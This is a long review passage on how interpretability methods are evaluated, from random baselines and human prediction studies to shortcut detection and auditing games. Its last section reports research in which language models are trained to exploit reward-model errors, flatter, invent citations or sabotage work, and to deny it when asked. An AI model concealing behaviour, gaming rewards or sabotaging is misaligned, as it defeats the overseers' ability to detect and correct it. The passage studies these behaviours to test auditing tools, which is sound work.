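If seven out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 8/101, or 0.079, which misses the usual 0.05 cut-off. The test can take little compute, because 20 random networks are enough to meet the cut-off if none of them does as well as the trained network. In that case, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to read from its activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. A random network still gives "superb" and "dull" different activations, so a probe can learn which goes with good reviews. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

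The conclusion can also depend on the baseline. For a test of geography, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training taught those layers something about geography. If the researchers had compared the final layers only with guessing, they would also have attributed to those layers the information already in the embeddings.

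The researchers themselves call beating a random network a low bar. Their deeper worry is that several incompatible explanations might all clear it.

### When several explanations fit

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of an explanation that isn't identifiable. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

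Suppose a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to 0. The circuits containing only A, only B, and both always give the right output, so all three are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small, and each leaves out half of the mechanism.

A different experiment, which sets X to 0 and forces A to 1, rules out the circuit containing only B, because that circuit predicts 0 while the real network outputs 1. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a language model, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, an honest report lists every explanation that fits.

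Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how long that list can get. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic can do this in several ways. For example, a program could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

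The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning ways to assign logical steps to its neurons that were consistent with their activations. The researchers also took two candidate programs and searched the network for places that behaved like the programs' internal variables when their values were swapped. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both programs.

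Many of these explanations probably differ by only a connection or two, so the totals exaggerate the disagreement. But it is still a problem that two different programs can pass the same strict causal test, and the problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less of the network unused.

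Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models, which might be better or worse in this respect. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs outside logic puzzles.

### Can people predict the network?

Even a unique and correct explanation doesn't help someone who can't follow it, so researchers also test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the network will do.

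*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is one of the best such studies, with 1,150 participants and three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. In the third, a standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

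Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the whole cycle twice more. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters because a heatmap could otherwise give away the answer. One group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the network, in case any heatmap at all made people pay more attention. Here is the average accuracy over the three cycles:

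| Heatmap shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 20 points on the huskies. The largest gain on leaves was around 10 points, and no heatmap helped with the foxes. The type of heatmap accounted for about 9% of the variation between participants on huskies, a medium effect, and 4% on leaves, a small one. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no heatmap on both.

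Across methods and tasks, the deletion score had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores helped people least. Usefulness was more closely related to how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. If one class has snow in the background and the other has grass, a heatmap on the background is enough to show the difference, but a heatmap on a fox's ears doesn't show which feature of the ears matters. With six methods and three tasks, this explanation is only plausible, but it fits the results well.

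*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found a similar mismatch. People and a network both had to recognise facial expressions from only the pixels that an explanation method had marked as important. The choice of method affected people's accuracy much more than the network's. Deletion and insertion measure only the network's response, so they can easily miss what makes a heatmap useful to a person.

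### How far does 80% go?

The largest human study of single units is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine image networks. The study used the same task as Borowski and colleagues, with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images for each choice.

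With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

An 80% score sounds fairly good, but the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole of ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. With feature visualizations as references, it was close to chance. Units that were easy to understand in the original test did not reliably stay easy in the harder one. So people had learned what makes a unit fire most strongly, and not much about its ordinary behaviour. (For ResNet-50, the floor of 60% found in 2026 makes the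 original result less impressive still.)

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, so an automatic substitute would be valuable. Two obvious candidates, how rarely a unit fires and how tightly its activation is concentrated in one part of the image, failed to predict people's scores. A model that picks the test photograph most similar to the references does better, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that such a model closely approximates human judgements. Network Dissection's labels also agreed reasonably well with human raters in the last layer of AlexNet, though not in the first. But a substitute that matches people's answers on an easy test will miss the same things the test misses.

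### Language models in place of people

Most recent work on predicting a model's behaviour uses a language model as the participant. This is cheap and sometimes gives the same result as a human study. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both human and language-model participants. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, a model's answer to it and a related question, and had to predict the model's answer to the second question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second might be about a sports car. Participants made the prediction without the model's explanation of its first answer, then again with it.

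The explanations helped both the human participants and the two judge models, raising the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger's by about 15. It made little difference whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

These gains may overstate how much the explanations helped. Practice could account for some of the human improvement, since everyone saw the explanations second. Colin, Fel and colleagues avoided this by giving each condition to different people. The weaker judge started at 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, probably because judges could decline to answer and this counted as a miss. An explanation could therefore raise the score just by making a judge more willing to guess. Still, the result illustrates that an explanation can help people predict a model even if it misdescribes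 how the model reached its answer.

A language model can also score well without an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet language models that saw only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

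Adding explanations changed the simulators' predictions only slightly. In one comparison, the SAE's explanation of the "dentist" class included terms like "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another method's included "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", yet both scored 0.712. Explanations made the clearest difference for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

The usual fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that a simulator has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that gives only the name of the class and contains no information about how the classifier works. It beat every real method because it revealed what the hidden label stood for. They recommend including this baseline whenever the names are hidden, testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several simulators.

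Their results came out in September 2026. In November, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still used a model as a stand-in for people, citing earlier studies that found a positive correlation between the two. That correlation gives the substitution some support, but it comes from particular models and tasks, and people may not take the same shortcuts as a language model.

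### When a proxy is good enough

A score can be useful without measuring understanding. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control a model. They point to a dispute over DAS, the method that searches for a variable's direction in a model's activations. Critics showed that changing the direction can change the output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied that the method still predicts and controls the behaviour. Both sides can be right, because someone who only wants to change the output doesn't need the normal pathway.

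This reply works only if someone has checked the proxy against the outcome that matters, in a similar setting. Grad-CAM's 20-point gain on huskies would have been a very poor guide to its value on foxes. The proxy also has to beat a baseline that explains nothing, since even a benchmark of practical usefulness can produce spurious positive results, as the class-name trick shows.

A score also has to remain reliable when people use it to choose between explanations. It can correlate well with quality across a wide range of explanations and still be poor at picking between similar ones, as faithfulness is with circuits. Researchers can address this by measuring the real outcome again on whatever the score selected. An engineer who uses SAE scores to shortlist features for steering a model can steer with those features and check the result, so an imperfect score does little harm. Someone who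 wants assurance about how a model will behave in untested situations has no such outcome to check, and needs much stronger evidence that the explanation is right.

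## Do these measurements find biases and erratic behaviour in classifiers?

These measurements are fairly good at confirming a bias someone already suspects, but much less reliable at revealing one nobody has thought of. A bias is hidden when a classifier relies on a shortcut, or on a protected attribute such as gender, and its accuracy does not reveal this. Erratic behaviour means sharp failures on inputs that look ordinary, such as labelling a photograph of a dinner table "cicada" because it contains a fork.

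A classifier can have high validation accuracy despite a hidden bias. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose equipment gave the images different colours. In the training data, 98% of one hospital's images showed cancer and 98% of the other's showed healthy tissue. The network classified 198 of 200 validation images correctly, and the two it got wrong were the only two with their combination of hospital and diagnosis. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination, accuracy fell to 55% overall and 9% on the worst combination.

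Splitting the results by hospital exposes the problem immediately, but only someone who already suspects the colour would think to do it. Interpretability tools are supposed to help people who don't yet suspect anything. Users usually score many neurons or explanations, look for outliers or clusters, and guess what the classifier is using. They then need to test the guess by changing the input or the component and measuring the effect.

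### Clustering the heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The researchers compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on a standard set of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a classifier's output score back to the input pixels, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output score.

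For some horse photographs, the older classifier's heatmap concentrated on the bottom left corner, which contained a small tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly changed the neural network's output. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

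The researchers found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. They then introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort heatmaps automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, and usually shrink it.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is. One common formula is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two heatmaps and σ sets how quickly similarity fades.
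3. Link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, and use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to find groups that have few links between them.
4. Look at examples from each group and work out what the classifier was using.

With σ = 1, two heatmaps that are 1 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two that are 3 apart have a similarity of only 0.01. Images that the classifier recognises in the same way therefore tend to be grouped together, even if the photographs look quite different.

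The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: one for horses and riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for source tags (one for upright photographs and one for wide ones). This was a good check of the method, but the researchers already knew about the tags.

SpRAy showed that the neural network was using padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this use of the padding when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

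### Does the heatmap cover the object?

People can also look for outliers by measuring how well heatmaps overlap the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi, in *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, use the Tversky index:

T = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A∖B| + β|B∖A|)

A is the set of pixels on the object, and B is the set of pixels where the heatmap exceeds a threshold. The weight α penalises parts of the object that the heatmap misses, and β penalises background that it includes. If both weights are 1, the index equals IoU.

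Suppose the object covers 600 pixels, the heatmap covers 400 and they share 300. The heatmap misses 300 object pixels and includes 100 background pixels. With a weight of α = 0.2 on the missed pixels and β = 0.8 on the background pixels, the index is 300/(300 + 60 + 80), or 0.68. With the weights reversed, it is 300/(300 + 240 + 20), or 0.54. Someone mainly worried about background shortcuts would choose a high β. To score a whole network, Colombo and colleagues average the index over their test images at a series of thresholds and take the area under the resulting curve.

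The paper compares five networks on 300 photographs that all five had labelled correctly. With both weights set to 0.5, the areas ranged from 0.46 for MobileNet to 0.30 for a vision transformer, although the two networks' validation accuracies were only a point apart. (The paper's text swaps the roles of α and β in its formula, so the scores with unequal weights are hard to interpret.) For some photographs of parachutes, the transformer's heatmap highlighted only the background.

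That is a reason to suspect that the transformer uses the sky to recognise parachutes, but it isn't proof, because Colombo and colleagues did not change the backgrounds to see whether the predictions changed. Their heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which later benchmarks found unreliable on some vision transformers, so the low score may be due more to Grad-CAM than to the network. The index also can't detect a bias that depends on features of the object itself. For example, if a classifier judged people by their skin colour, its heatmap could still cover the person perfectly.

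### Searching for a suspected cue

Labelled neurons let people search inside a network for a particular cue. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a method that learned to describe neurons from about 60,000 human descriptions. Given the image regions E that activate a neuron most, it looks for the description d with the highest value of:

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

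Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions that way, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use the same words regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions. For example, if "green areas" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.00001, their scores using natural logarithms are −3.0 and −2.3. MILAN would therefore choose "grass near animals", even though people are half as likely to say it about these regions.

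In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object, half of which had the correct name printed in the corner. When they tested it on photographs with random names in the corner, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 points, less than half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text. The researchers had used the misleading photographs to decide how many neurons to delete, and the gain was 3.1 points when they decided without them. Deleting neurons by the same procedure but ignoring the descriptions gained less than one point, so the descriptions were useful.

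The researchers also examined networks trained on photographs with blurred faces, a common way to protect privacy. MILAN found 142 face neurons in these networks, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Some seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces, but the researchers did not test whether these neurons affected any predictions. In both experiments, they searched the descriptions for words related to a cue they already had in mind.

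Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did something similar with SAE features. They trained a classifier on biographies with the same gender shortcut as in the SCR metric for SAEs: every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy, asks a person which ones are irrelevant to the task, and ablates those. The researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

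| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the answers were unrelated to gender, they would match it about 50% of the time. SHIFT comes very close to this rate and does nearly as well as training on balanced data. Ablating the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender predictions worked much worse, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

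In principle, SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the bias in advance, because a person only has to decide whether each feature is relevant to the profession. But the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. A fairer test of whether SHIFT helps people discover a bias would use judges who didn't already know about it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a faster method that needs fewer features on the same biographies, but its researchers also picked out the gender features by hand.

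Human judgement can also make a bias worse. In *FIND* (2020), crowdworkers looked at word clouds for a text classifier's features, and the researchers disabled the features that seemed unsuitable. This reduced gender bias on biographies but increased it on two datasets of abusive comments. Many features there responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, so it wasn't obvious whether to keep them. The bias mostly fell when one annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 out of 30 on average.

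### Planting faults and looking for them

A more rigorous test of these tools is to plant a fault and see whether people can find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that the network had learned the shortcut, they added the same cue to images it had put in other classes. They counted a network as biased if this moved more than 85% of those images into the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

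When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the network images that contained it, the heatmaps highlighted it, but so did heatmaps from normal networks. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, heatmaps from plain gradients scored 0.71 for the biased network and 0.76 for the normal one, so a highlighted tag did not show which network relied on it. The heatmaps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

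They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Without explanations, the biased classifier got a median rating of 4. Among people who did not know about the possible shortcuts, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered this to 3, so they were more cautious but did not reject it. Among people who did know, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user chooses, so people can use it to check their suspicions.

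*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. That is compatible with the drop from 4 to 3, but a useful signal in the explanations doesn't help much if people can't interpret it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for erratic behaviour using an image network they had trained with 12 trojans, deliberate faults that make a particular trigger produce a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, including the fork that produced "cicada". The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 points.

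The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than an edge detector. The researchers then tried nine methods that generate or assemble images likely to set off the fault, without needing an example of the trigger. In all, 1,000 people used the results to try to pick the right trigger from eight options.

No single method led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it. Nobody reliably found the style triggers. Images based on neurons inside the network helped less than images based directly on the output for the wrong label, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find faults by studying individual neurons. Showing people the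 images from all nine methods gave the best results, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

Real faults would probably be harder to find than planted triggers. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. The multiple-choice questions also included the right answer, so people only had to recognise the trigger, whereas someone investigating a real network would have to think of the fault themselves.

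### Have newer methods done better?

Delzer and Bender (2026) tried SpRAy's clustering on nine versions of five datasets, to separate the images on which a network used a shortcut from the rest. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The method failed on the cancer classifier that had confused hospitals with diagnoses, and on both versions of a hair-colour classifier that used gender as a shortcut. A source tag is always in roughly the same place, but gender shows in the hair, chin, eyebrows and make-up, so the heatmaps don't form clear clusters.

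Some of the five successes needed a lot of tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated them. This was a deliberately hard test, since most of the datasets had only eight training images in each rare group. But rare groups are often the ones people worry about in medicine. Bad labels can also do harm when people use them to correct a network. On images of ovarian follicles, one correction method raised average accuracy across the groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. (The test set had only about 150 images, so these figures are rough.)

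Clustering seems to work better when the shortcut is a distinct event. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) group the moments in a recording that matter most to a classifier's predictions, and people then check the groups for anything suspicious. The method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause, in datasets built to contain them.

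Other recent work starts with a bias that researchers already suspect. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses known sensitive attributes to locate shortcuts in images. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) studies how a speech-translation model chooses between masculine and feminine words. Hiding the 5% of the audio with the highest attribution scores turned more than 70% of the feminine terms masculine, counting only terms that the model still produced. This is good evidence that the attribution found relevant sounds, although the model's tendency to default to masculine forms may account for some of the switches.

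The most systematic recent attempt at discovery is Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*. They looked for shortcuts in two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible shortcuts as short yes-or-no programs, such as a check for negation in the second sentence.
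2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the right answer.
4. If this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

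Ten patterns reached the last two steps. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but the test didn't show that either model used this pattern. Looking only at correlations in the data would have suggested a bias that the models don't seem to have.

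As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the procedure on film review classifiers, where words like "superb" are legitimate evidence, and it found no shortcuts among 13 patterns. This result offers limited reassurance because the rewriting step has to keep a positive review positive. It would probably replace "superb" with another word of praise, so the prediction would stay the same even if the classifier relied entirely on such words.

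Most of the ten patterns were already known, and the researchers chose these two models partly because earlier work had established their biases. A test on toxic comments came closer to discovery because the procedure wasn't told which groups to look for. It found patterns matching six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled in the dataset, all except "male" and "female". The procedure also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a yes-or-no program, such as a general style of writing.

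UNMASK treats the classifier as a black box and tests guesses about its behaviour, without using heatmaps, neurons or features. Its success is therefore little evidence that interpretability metrics are useful. To show that, the metrics would have to find shortcuts that this simpler approach misses, and the studies described here do not compare the two directly.

UNMASK and the clustering methods are also both limited to existing examples. If no photograph in the dataset contains a fork, neither will reveal that a fork makes the network answer "cicada". Methods that generate their own images can search for such a trigger, but in Casper and colleagues' test, people using even the best of these methods were wrong at least half the time.

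## Can interpretability tools find behaviour that a language model conceals?

Interpretability tools can sometimes find behaviour that a language model conceals, but on the main benchmark for this, the best prompting tools find more. Researchers test this with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked, then score whether investigators who haven't been told the behaviour can find it. The researchers know the correct answer because they trained the behaviour into the model, as with the trojans planted in image classifiers.

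### The 2025 game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around one version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a human rater would. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude that reward models really make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it seems to have learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

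Four teams investigated the model, starting with a period of open exploration. The organisers then gave each team one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data as well as the model succeeded, while the fourth, which had no training data, failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the reward model errors.

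The best team succeeded with 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the SAE features that it activated until one led to the documents. An ordinary search of the training data for texts with a similar meaning worked equally well. SAEs did better on a different query, in which the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching for similar texts returned only recipes, while the active features included some about reward model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

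The result comes from one model and four teams, which is too few to rank the methods, and Anthropic advises against trying. A real model's training data may also not contain a set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

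Winning without the training data is much harder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool made of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. An AI auditor with this tool and no training data found the root cause in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

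### Fifty-six models instead of one

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model got milder training against confessing and the other stricter training. According to their March announcement, models trained on documents initially confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and the stricter training cut this to about 2%.

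The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and can always chat with the model it is investigating. The benchmark compares 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each add a different tool.

- Three tools change how the agent prompts the model. They let it write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue a raw text outside any conversation.
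- Three more do the same with a helper model, which writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time.
- One provides results from Petri, an automated behaviour tester.
- Five use the model's activations: SAE features, the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activations into word predictions), activation oracles, and two kinds of steering, which adds a direction to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

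After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. The run succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each configuration gets 896 runs.

### Ten guesses and no penalty

This rule rewards breadth. One right guess among nine wrong ones counts as much as a single right guess, and the agent's instructions encourage it to finish close to the limit if it has enough plausible candidates. If every run listed ten different behaviours, at least 90% of the guesses would be wrong even at a perfect score. (Some of the "wrong" guesses might describe real faults that Llama already had.)

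That is reasonable if the aim is to produce leads for people to check. But the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent knows this from its instructions, whereas a company auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The scores also need to be compared with a baseline from guessing, because some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, are common complaints about chatbots, and an agent could get some right without querying the model.

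Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a game in which false alarms did count. It included two benign models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. A human researcher working with an automated tester classified all five correctly. Coin flips would do so one time in 32. The tester's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured this. The audit used the models' behaviour, not their activations.

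### Prompting did better than interpretability

These are the AuditBench results for chat and some of the tools:

| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuation, with helper | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Start of the reply, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri results | 30.9% |
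| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The figures in the March announcement were about 37% for chat alone and over 50% for the best prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues then found a bug in the data for the stricter training. They retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, and the main conclusions did not change.

If all 896 runs were independent, the margin of error for chat alone would be about 3 points. But runs on the same model have a lot in common, so the true margin is probably larger. Differences of a few points are therefore best treated as ties.

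How much the interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers trained the model. On models trained on documents, with the milder training against confessing, the agent averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% using chat alone. On models trained on conversations, with the same milder training, it scored about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered the agent's score by 3 to 4 points on average.

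The prompting tools had a similar weakness. Raw text continuation scored 87% and 83% on the two groups trained on documents, but averaged only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. The format probably helped with the first two groups, since their training had also involved continuing documents. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stricter training, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

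Interpretability tools helped considerably with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. However, two prompting tools reached 15. None of the interpretability tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

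### Activation oracles

Activation oracles were among the strongest interpretability tools on AuditBench. An oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-English questions about them. It is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests.

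On the easiest type of AuditBench model, oracles beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. That count is weak evidence by itself, because a tool with no effect would win at least eight of 14 comparisons about 40% of the time, ignoring ties. The size of the gains on particular behaviours, such as the rise from one successful run to 14, is better evidence.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with oracles: they make things up, give vague answers, and are hard to evaluate because of "text inversion". An oracle may work out from the activations what text the model was processing, then answer from that text. Its answer can then be correct without revealing anything that isn't in the transcript. Changes to the training made oracles noticeably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

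One way to avoid text inversion is to train a model to keep a word secret and ask the oracle for the word. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) uses this task because a correct answer can come only from the activations. But an oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't good evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can miss specific concepts that are present in the activations.

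### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little help. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes for it.

Agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. The helper versions probably did better because they generate many varied prompts without relying on the agent's initiative.

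Noisy tools also distract agents. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents then wasted time on false leads. Agents that read Petri's results questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri.

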